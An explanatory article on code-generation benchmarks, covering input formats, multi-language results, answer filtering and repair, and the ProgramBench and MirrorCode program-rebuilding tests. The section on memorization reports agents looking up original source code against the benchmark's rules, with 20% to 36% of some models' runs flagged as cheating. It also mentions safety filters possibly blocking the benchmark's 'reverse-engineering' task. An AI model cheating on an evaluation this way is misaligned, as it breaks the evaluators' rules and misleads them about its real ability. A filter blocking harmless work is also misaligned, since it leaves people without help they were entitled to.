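| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.2% | 95.9% | 92.8% |

OlympicCoder-7B more than doubled its LiveCodeBench score but got worse at short functions. The 32-billion-parameter version matches the DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench but trails it by about 6 points on both function benchmarks. Training only on full programs may therefore make a model worse at writing functions. The evidence is weak, however, because OlympicCoder's training solutions were in C++ and all three benchmarks test Python, so the change of language could have caused the loss.

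Training on more contest problems can also raise a model's score on one benchmark and lower it on another. The 7-billion-parameter *rStar-Coder* model scored 91.0% on MBPP and 49.7% on LiveCodeBench when trained only on problems written by people. Adding the machine-written problems raised its LiveCodeBench score to 57.3% and lowered its MBPP score to 87.9%.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues can't show whether the training format matters, because they converted MBPP to stdin as well, so their models trained and took the test in the same format. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same problems, one with functions and the other with full programs, and then test both copies on new problems in both formats. If the two copies scored equally well in each format, the choice of training format would not matter.

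### The same stdin problems in twelve languages

Multi-LCB shows how much a model's training can matter when the problems, tests and stdin format stay the same. Ivanova and colleagues ran 24 models in twelve programming languages. The table shows pass@1 for four of the models in seven of the languages, on problems from February to May 2025.

| Model | Python | C++ | Java | Go | Ruby | Rust | Scala |
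|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 71.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 69.9% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 | 74.0% | 75.8% | 73.9% | 56.7% | 49.4% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 44.2% | 40.8% | 11.5% | 18.3% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 27.5% | 26.9% | 30.5% | 23.9% | 24.6% | 24.7% | 24.5% |

OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solves most of these problems in Python, so it can clearly find the algorithms, but it solves only about one in 36 in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the gap to training, because the model's developers didn't explicitly train it on several languages and reasoning models in general seem to have been trained mostly in Python. The last row of the table supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-Coder, from the model family on which NVIDIA built the Nemotron model, is far weaker in Python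 but solves nine times as many problems as Nemotron in Rust.

The Nemotron model can still solve 18.3% of the Rust problems when given ten attempts at each. Its low Rust score may also have causes other than training data. Rust programs often fail to compile because of small type mistakes that Python would accept or never check. Old software may lower some scores too. GPT-OSS-120B does worst in Scala and C#, and Ivanova and colleagues list Scala 2.11.8, released in 2016, and the older Mono system for C#. Programs that use newer features of those languages would not compile.

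OlympicCoder-32B is a partial exception to the training explanation. Its developers trained it on C++ solutions, yet on a somewhat larger set of Multi-LCB problems it scores 51.3% in Python and 51.9% in C++. Skill can evidently carry over between languages when the starting model already performs well in both.

These results show that a model can write an algorithm in a familiar form and still fail to write it in an unfamiliar one. They don't measure how much the stdin format lowers scores, because there are no function-level scores outside Python to compare with. The 60-point drop between languages is also weak evidence of the likely drop between formats, since a new language changes every line of a program and a new format changes only a few.

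### Format hints and input instructions

Showing a model an example is an easy way to help it with an unfamiliar format. Chen and colleagues measured every Codex score on APPS with a sample case added to the prompt, so the gain from that example is unknown. On HumanEval Pro, which doesn't use stdin but was also unfamiliar to the models, one worked example added 2 to 9 points. Prompts for contest problems now normally include the sample cases, so current scores already reflect any gain from them.

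Instructions about the reply's format can matter as much as instructions about the input. Hajali and Budvytis (2023), in *Function-constrained Program Synthesis*, tested three prompts on HumanEval. GPT-4 solved 67.1% of the problems with only the benchmark's text, 73.7% when "Complete the code" was added, and 85.4% when the prompt specified a reply format and a program extracted the code. GPT-3.5 rose from 34.1% to 70.0% and then 71.3%. HumanEval problems are all functions, so the gains come from cleaner replies, not from better I/O code. Extraction problems have largely gone away, and Wang and colleagues report failures in fewer than 0.1% of their Qwen2.5 models' replies. The only sentence about I/O in their prompt tells the model to use `input()` and `print()`.

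Explicit input instructions seem to have produced a much larger gain in the experiment by Leins and colleagues, where a rewritten Codeforces prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 20% to 82%. Their main results suggest that the gain was this large mostly because the original prompt was bad. In those tests, five models from 2026 attempted 200 problems in each of three subjects, including Codeforces. Some runs used only the plain task text, while others used optimized prompts, and many of these also gave the model several calls to revise its answer or choose among answers. Averaged over the five models, none of these multi-call methods beat the plain text by more than 4.5 points in any subject. If detailed input instructions raised a typical model's score by 62 points, the methods that included them should have had a much larger advantage.

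The optimized prompt described a restriction on how programs could read input in that test environment, which the starting prompt left out. A model that isn't told about such a restriction can fail most problems regardless of its ability, and a sentence in the prompt fixes that. One of the five models could still have gained more than the average.

Supplying the code that reads the input should help more reliably than describing it, because the model can't make mistakes in that code. None of these experiments measures the gain, but it can't exceed the loss from the whole stdin format, which is roughly 2 to 8 points for models from 2025 and probably less for the strongest current ones.

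### Choosing among answers by running them

Sample cases can also filter a model's answers, and Chen and colleagues call the resulting score filtered pass@k. The table compares it with the score for a single answer and with the share of problems that at least one of 1,000 answers solved.

| APPS level | One answer | One answer that passes the samples | Any of 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 4.14% | 22.78% | 25.02% |
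| Interview | 0.14% | 2.64% | 3.70% |
| Competition | 0.02% | 3.04% | 3.23% |

Three sample cases were enough to recover 71% to 94% of what the thousand answers could solve. The filter works because most wrong programs fail the samples. Suppose an answer is correct with probability p, and a wrong answer passes the samples with probability q. The chance that an answer which passes is correct is then

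$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

If 4% of a model's answers are correct and 1% of its wrong answers pass the sample tests, an answer that passes has an 81% chance of being correct, twenty times the chance for an unfiltered answer. If those rates are 70% and 20%, filtering raises the chance only from 70% to 92%. Strong models therefore gain less, and their wrong answers are probably also more likely to pass the samples. Filtering catches most I/O mistakes but misses those that happen to work on the samples, such as reading a list one digit at a time.

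A model can also write extra tests of its own, some of which will be wrong. Wang and colleagues work out when such tests still help. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. Let $p_u$ be the chance that a test is correct, $p_{01}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. On average, each test puts a correct program ahead of a wrong one by

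$$\mu = p_u(1-p_{01}) - (1-p_u)\,p_{00}$$

If μ is positive, the correct program is almost always chosen once there are enough tests. On CodeContests, only 26.7% of the tests written by Qwen2.5-7B were correct. With $p_{01}$ at 40% and $p_{00}$ at 10%, close to the rates that Wang and colleagues report for one of their trained models, μ is 0.267 × 0.6 − 0.733 × 0.1 = 0.09. A set of mostly wrong tests can therefore still favor the correct program, because a wrong program's output rarely matches the wrong answer in a test. Choosing among 16 answers with these tests raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on CodeContests from 21.2% to 25.8%.

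The next table shows the effect of choosing among 16 answers with 16 self-written tests, before any of the special training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 36.4% → 51.7% | 72.5% → 78.1% | 65.4% → 69.5% |
| MBPP | 76.3% → 83.2% | 88.4% → 90.1% | 88.4% → 88.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% → 45.1% | 74.5% → 80.0% | 68.1% → 73.4% |
| CodeContests | 25.6% → 33.4% | 53.0% → 58.3% | 51.3% → 56.9% |
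| Codeforces | 7.3% → 12.5% | 28.8% → 38.5% | 22.8% → 34.1% |
| Average gain | 9.4 points | 5.6 points | 5.2 points |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models gain less from this method because long reasoning already provides much of the benefit. Qwen3-4B's average gain is well below that of Qwen2.5-14B, but it is close to the 6.3 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained. Both newer models also gain a lot on Codeforces. They have little left to gain on MBPP, but on harder problems they often find a correct answer in some attempts and miss it in others. The method raised the cost per problem for GPT-4.1 mini on LiveCodeBench from about $0.0006 to $0.032.

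In Multi-LCB, the larger reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B solved 71.1% of the newest Python problems with one answer and 87.0% when any of ten answers counted, so a perfect filter over ten answers would add about 16 points. Models that already solve about 90% of LiveCodeBench can gain at most about 10 points.

Choosing among answers without running the code is less promising. In one method Leins and colleagues tested, the model wrote three answers and picked one by reading them. No such method, including debate between copies of the model, gained more than 4.6 points on average over a single answer with an optimized prompt. These methods used about two to four times as many tokens as prompting with the plain task text.

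### Running and repairing a program

A model can also run its program and use the result to correct the code. Suppose its program for the pair problem reads only the first line, so it prints 0 instead of 4 on the sample input. If the harness returns both numbers, the model can see that it never read the list and fix the program in one step. Running the sample won't show that a correct program is too slow, because the sample input is tiny.

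Wang and colleagues tried two repair methods from earlier work. In AlphaCodium, the model writes eight programs and revises each twice after running the public tests and twice more after running tests that it wrote itself. In S*, the model also writes eight programs, corrects them for up to four rounds using the public tests, and then compares the remaining programs in pairs using new tests. Across these two methods and a third without repair, their specially trained 14-billion-parameter model scored an average of 8.1 points higher than the original Qwen2.5-14B using the same methods. This difference measures the effect of the training and doesn't show how much either model gained from repair.

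In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o3-mini had 45 more submissions that failed the sample cases than human contestants did, which is the best clue to how much running and repairing code helps. Repair would have fixed only some of them, since a program with the wrong algorithm needs a different one, which the model may not find.

Leins and colleagues had the model criticize and rewrite its own answer up to two times without running the code. The gain from this revision falls under the same 4.6-point limit. This is little evidence about repair with real test results, which give the model information that it can't get by rereading its code.

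Repair works only if the harness reports failures correctly. If a faulty stand-in for stdin makes a correct program crash, the model will use its attempts to rewrite code that already worked.

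## Do the same difficulties hold for much larger programs?

Some of them do. An AI system that rebuilds a real command-line tool still has to match the expected output exactly, handle inputs that nobody described to it, and choose how to structure the program. Reading stdin is now a minor difficulty, because the system can run its code and see when it has misread the input. The harder parts are finding out what the program should do and keeping thousands of lines consistent. In tests published in May 2026, nine strong models tried to rebuild 200 existing programs, and no model fully rebuilt any of them.

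These tests use agents, which are language models that work in a loop. An agent issues a terminal command, reads the result and decides what to do next, so it can write files, compile them and repair its own mistakes for hours.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) turned 200 open-source projects into tasks. The projects range from small utilities to the video converter FFmpeg, the database SQLite and the PHP interpreter. The median project has 8,635 lines of code, almost 300 times the length of an average LiveCodeBench solution, and the largest has 2.7 million. According to *SpecFirst* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, 107 of the projects are in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, and one each in Java and Haskell.

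For each task, the agent gets the compiled program and its user documentation. It can run the program but can't read its machine code. It has no source code, tests or internet access. It must submit source code, in any language, and a script that builds a working program from it.

Suppose the pair-counting program were a small tool of this kind. The agent might begin like this:

```
$ ./executable --help
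usage: pairs --sum K [--json] [FILE]
$ printf '1 5 3 3 3\n' | ./executable --sum 6
4
$ printf '1 5 3 3 3\n' | ./executable --sum 6 --json
{"sum": 6, "pairs": 4}
$ printf '\n' | ./executable --sum 6
pairs: no numbers given
$ echo $?
2
```

The last command shows the exit code, a number that a program returns to indicate whether it succeeded. A contest problem would guarantee at least two numbers, so a contest program never has to handle an empty list. Here the agent learns about the error message and the exit code only if it tries an empty input.

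### Tests that look only at behavior

The tests run the agent's program from outside, so they work whatever language or structure it has. A test for the imaginary tool could look like this:

```python
import subprocess

def test_empty_input():
    done = subprocess.run(["./executable", "--sum", "6"],
                          input="\n", capture_output=True, text=True)
    assert "no numbers given" in done.stderr
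    assert done.returncode == 2
```

Other tests check the text on stdout or the files that a command creates.

Yang and colleagues had an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the tests. Unlike the agents that later attempt the task, this one could read the original source code and the project's own tests. It measured which lines of the original its tests had executed and kept adding tests to reach the rest. A separate check flagged weak tests, such as those that verified only the exit code, and the agent revised them. Finally, the researchers dropped any test that the original program failed or that a dummy program passed.

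This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests executed 79.7% of the original program's lines on average, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. This comparison favors the generated tests a little, because many of the projects' own tests check single functions. On twelve projects with existing suites that test the whole program, the generated tests covered 62% of the lines and the existing suites covered 66%.

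A task counts as solved only if the rebuilt program passes every test. Another reported measure is how often a program passes at least 95% of them.

### How the models did

Each of the nine models made one attempt at each task, with limits of six hours and 1,000 steps.

| Model | Solved | At least 95% of tests passed | Average model calls | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
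| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 124 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 89 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 16 | $0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 0% | 18 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 0% | 15 | $0.03 |

The median run passed 32% of its tests, and 207 of the 1,800 runs (11.5%) passed at least 75%. All the models did better on small tools such as the file manager nnn than on FFmpeg or PHP. Yang and colleagues warn against reading the share of tests passed as the share of the program that works, because a single failed test can point to a basic fault.

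The main score is very strict because a program must pass every test. If the tests were independent, a program with a 99.9% chance of passing each of 770 tests would pass all of them less than half the time.

In 98.1% of the runs, the agent decided it had finished before time ran out, usually with most of the hidden tests still failing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost seven times as much per task as Claude Opus 4.7 and got fewer programs past 95%, so longer work alone didn't help.

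OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the first task within days of the benchmark's release. Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, reported that it succeeded at two settings for how long it reasons, once with a program in C and once in Python. On May 11, the benchmark's website (ProgramBench, 2026) showed that GPT-5.5 at its highest setting had solved 0.5% of tasks (one task) and passed at least 95% of the tests on 13.5% of tasks (27 tasks).

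The newest available score is for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a score of 7.0%, third among 66 models, which is almost certainly its ProgramBench result. The stated error of 1.81 points matches 14 solved tasks out of 200.

The 7.0% may understate what the model can do, because safety filters may have interfered. When they block a request to one of Anthropic's Fable models, a weaker Claude model can answer instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a 100% rate of such fallbacks on ProgramBench for the earlier Claude Fable 5. The benchmark's instructions call the task "a reverse-engineering benchmark", which may set off a filter meant to stop hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the new filters block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but they may still have affected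 this result.

### The code that agents wrote

When free to choose a language, the agents used Python in 36% of all runs, Rust in 25%, Go in 20%, C or C++ in 13% and shell scripts in 6%, although none of the original programs was in Python. They used the original's language in half of the runs overall, with rates of 70% for Go projects, 46% for C and C++ projects and 44% for Rust projects. (The paper's wording could also mean that 44% and 46% changed language, but then the overall match would be 58%, not 50%.) In a podcast interview with the lead researcher, John Yang, Snorkel AI noted that the GPT models in particular favor Python even where it seems to be a disadvantage.

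Yang and colleagues compared the structure of the rebuilt and original programs only for the 207 runs that passed at least 75% of the tests. The median rebuilt program had 1,173 lines, against 3,068 for the original, and 3 files against 15. The agents also wrote far fewer but longer functions. The table gives the median number of functions.

| Model | Functions in the original | Functions in the rebuilt program | Average length in the original | Average length in the rebuilt program |
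|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 133 | 39 | 25 lines | 29 lines |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 182 | 44 | 24 lines | 35 lines |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 10 | 26 lines | 42 lines |
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 9 | 24 lines | 26 lines |

The difference in length comes partly from the move to Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Go, and probably partly from missing features, since these programs could fail up to a quarter of the tests. The originals also contain years of work by a median of 22 contributors per project, and teams have more reasons than an agent working alone to split code into files.

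Some models hardly revised their code. GPT-5.4 usually wrote nearly the whole program in one step, and in 39.5% of its runs it never changed a file after creating it. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6 modified files 18.3 times per run on average. The tests don't measure structure, so writing a single long file doesn't lower an agent's score unless it leads to mistakes.

### Forcing a different language

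Yang and colleagues repeated the test but did not let the agent use the original program's language. If a model had been reproducing source code it remembered from training, this rule should have made that harder and lowered its score.

Scores fell noticeably for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but all three GPT models improved by 4.2%, and the other four models barely changed. The share of programs in Python rose from 36% to 51%. The researchers suggest that models are poor at judging which language suits them, so the rule pushed some of them toward one they handle better.

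The drop for the two Opus models could mean that they had relied on remembered code, or just that they write better Rust and Go than Python. The GPT models' results are evidence that their scores don't come mainly from recall. These results also suggest that Python is less of a handicap than it looks, at least in tests that check behavior and not speed.

### The same model on MirrorCode

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, built a similar benchmark called MirrorCode with METR, an organization that tests what AI agents can do. Claude Opus 4.7 solved none of the ProgramBench tasks, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that its solve rate on MirrorCode was 56%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

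| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200 | 25 |
| What the agent gets | Program and documentation | Program, documentation and example tests |
| Tests the agent can run | None | About two thirds, on average |
| What must match | Mostly stdout, exit codes and files | All text on stdout and stderr |
| Language | Agent's choice | Set by the task |
| Usual limit per attempt | 6 hours and 1,000 steps | 1 billion tokens, no time limit |
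| Needed to solve a task | All tests | All tests |

MirrorCode is at least as strict about output, since it compares stdout and stderr character by character. The biggest difference is probably that MirrorCode has visible tests, so an agent can score its program at any point, see which cases fail, and have a reason to keep working. A ProgramBench agent has to come up with its own comparisons with the original program, and it usually stops while much is still wrong.

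The agents also spent far more on MirrorCode than on ProgramBench. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a Go program for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. Its average cost on ProgramBench was $3.81 per task. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. One MirrorCode run on a larger program lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

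In the MirrorCode paper, as quoted by Clark (2026), 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run above 99%. No model solved the largest programs. The programs in MirrorCode and ProgramBench were also chosen differently, so we can't be certain that visible tests and spending explain the whole difference in scores. Still, Opus 4.7's 0% on ProgramBench clearly doesn't reflect a limit on the size of program it can write.

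### Benchmarks that supply more of the design

Yang and colleagues describe three other benchmarks that require a whole repository but specify its structure in advance. Commit0 removes the contents of every function and class from 54 Python libraries, and the model has to rewrite them. DevBench supplies requirement documents and design diagrams. NL2Repo-Bench describes the expected structure in prose, and the agent creates the files. In each case the model fills in functions and classes that someone else has named, much as it would in a very large function-level task.

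Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) tests models on rewriting programs in other languages. On October 29, 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra at 67.7%. Sonnet 5.5 used 352 million tokens per test and cost $75.83. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.1% for $6.51.

These scores are far above the 7.0% on ProgramBench. If the models can read the old program, as someone migrating code normally can, they don't have to discover what it does, which would remove much of the work. The accuracy figure may also include partial credit, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable.

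### Old difficulties at a larger scale

Large programs have as much of a problem with exact output as contest programs do, and they have more output to match. A contest program prints one kind of answer, while a tool with 40 commands has 40 output formats, and each command has its own options, error messages and exit codes. Opus 4.7's best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed on one rare case in a command that edits dates, so the task counted as unsolved under the strict rule that every test must pass.

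Larger programs are also more likely to receive inputs that their specifications don't cover. Contest authors list the limits on every value, and a model can rely on them. Documentation for a tool rarely specifies what happens with an empty file, a negative number or two options that conflict.

The freedom to choose a program's structure also matters more in a large program. It does little harm in a contest program, where only a few parts must agree, as the last sections showed. In a large tool, many commands depend on the same code. Suppose two commands of the pair tool read numbers, and the agent writes a separate reader for each. If it later learns that the original accepts `3.0` as a whole number and corrects only one reader, the other command stays wrong, whereas correcting a shared function would have fixed both.

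By contrast, the I/O mistakes that fail contest programs should be easy for these agents to catch. If a program prints `[4, 6]` where the original prints two lines, the agent can see the difference by running both on the same input. Pass rates on MirrorCode also suggest that agents catch such mistakes. A program that misread its main input would fail nearly every test, but according to The Decoder, models that fall short on MirrorCode typically pass 90% or more. The low scores on ProgramBench are harder to interpret, since a program that passes 32% of its tests might have any kind of fault.

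A tool's input can still be difficult. SQLite reads a query language and PHP reads a programming language, so a large part of what those programs do is interpret text, which is a different job from splitting a line of numbers at its spaces.

### Finding the specification and working for days

A contest statement is, in principle, a complete specification. In ProgramBench the specification is the original program's behavior, and the agent has to decide what to test. For four models that Yang and colleagues examined closely, running or inspecting the original took up 23% to 34% of all actions, second only to writing code. Claude models alternated between examining the original and writing code throughout a run, while GPT-5.4 did almost everything in its first 30 steps. *SpecFirst* makes this a separate stage, in which the agent works out the expected behavior before it starts writing the program.

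A model can see its whole contest program while it writes the last line, but agents on MirrorCode work for so long that the record of their work no longer fits in the model's context window. The benchmark's software then compresses the earlier part, which can lose details of old decisions. Anthropic lists ProgramBench under "long context" in the system card for Fable 5.1. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of this loss, so it is unknown how many failures come from lost details and how many from cases the agent never tried.

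### Tests for behavior that nobody documented

*Is ProgramBench Impossible?* objects that some tests check things an agent could not reasonably find. For example, the tests for seqtk, a bioinformatics tool, cover two subcommands, including `kfreq`, that don't appear in the material the agent receives. The agent that wrote the tests knew about them because it could read the source code.

Yang and colleagues anticipated the objection and reply that an agent can discover any tested behavior by running the same command on the original program. They also checked all 200 tasks and found no test that used an option or subcommand missing from the documentation. If the seqtk example is right, they missed at least one case. Being able to run a command also helps an agent little if it has no reason to guess the command's name.

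Hidden features can't explain a median of 32%, because most tests cover ordinary use. They could explain some of the near misses, such as the roughly 26 tasks where GPT-5.5 passed at least 95% of the tests but not all. The post proposes giving important features more weight and letting the agent see some test results, as MirrorCode does.

A commenter on the post noticed that 79 of one task's tests, about a tenth of the total, were marked as ignored because the original program failed them. The researchers discard such tests on purpose, so this is less worrying than it sounds. The commenter also found a task on which Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 71.5% of the tests and Opus 4.7 only 2.9%, possibly because a small mistake stopped almost everything from working. nickcheng0921 (2026), in *Thoughts on ProgramBench Part 1*, criticizes the use of a single run per model and task. With only one run, a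 fluke of this kind directly affects the score.

A rebuilt program can also fail exact tests because it doesn't copy the original's mistakes, such as a misspelled word in an error message. The agent can at least settle such details by running the original. Nobody seems to have measured how well people do on ProgramBench, so it is unclear how many of its tasks are practically impossible.

### Programs the models already know

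All 200 original programs are public, so models have probably seen much of their source code in training. Agents can also recognize the programs. In an early trial with internet access, Claude Opus 4.5 identified one from its help text and downloaded the source. When Yang and colleagues later allowed internet access but forbade looking up the code, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs as cheating, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Blocking internet access prevents these lookups, but it doesn't stop a model from using code it remembers from training.

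Press (2026), another of the benchmark's creators, replies that models don't memorize the answers, because scores began near 0%. Such low scores rule out word-for-word recall of whole programs, but not partial recall, because a model that remembered 90% of a program would still score zero.

Epoch AI has somewhat better evidence on memorization because it screened the MirrorCode programs for signs of it. Models rebuilt several programs that showed no signs and failed to rebuild some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorization did not dominate the results, but can't rule out that it helped somewhat.

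Training data that describes what a program does may help a model more than training data that contains the program's code. Many questions and answers about the data tool jq, for example, would cover most of its commands, options and odd cases, so a model trained on them has much less to discover. Rewriting jq in a different language would not remove that advantage. A fairer test would use programs that have never been public. MirrorCode's three private targets may not meet that standard, since Epoch AI describes the benchmark's tasks as rebuilding open-source programs.
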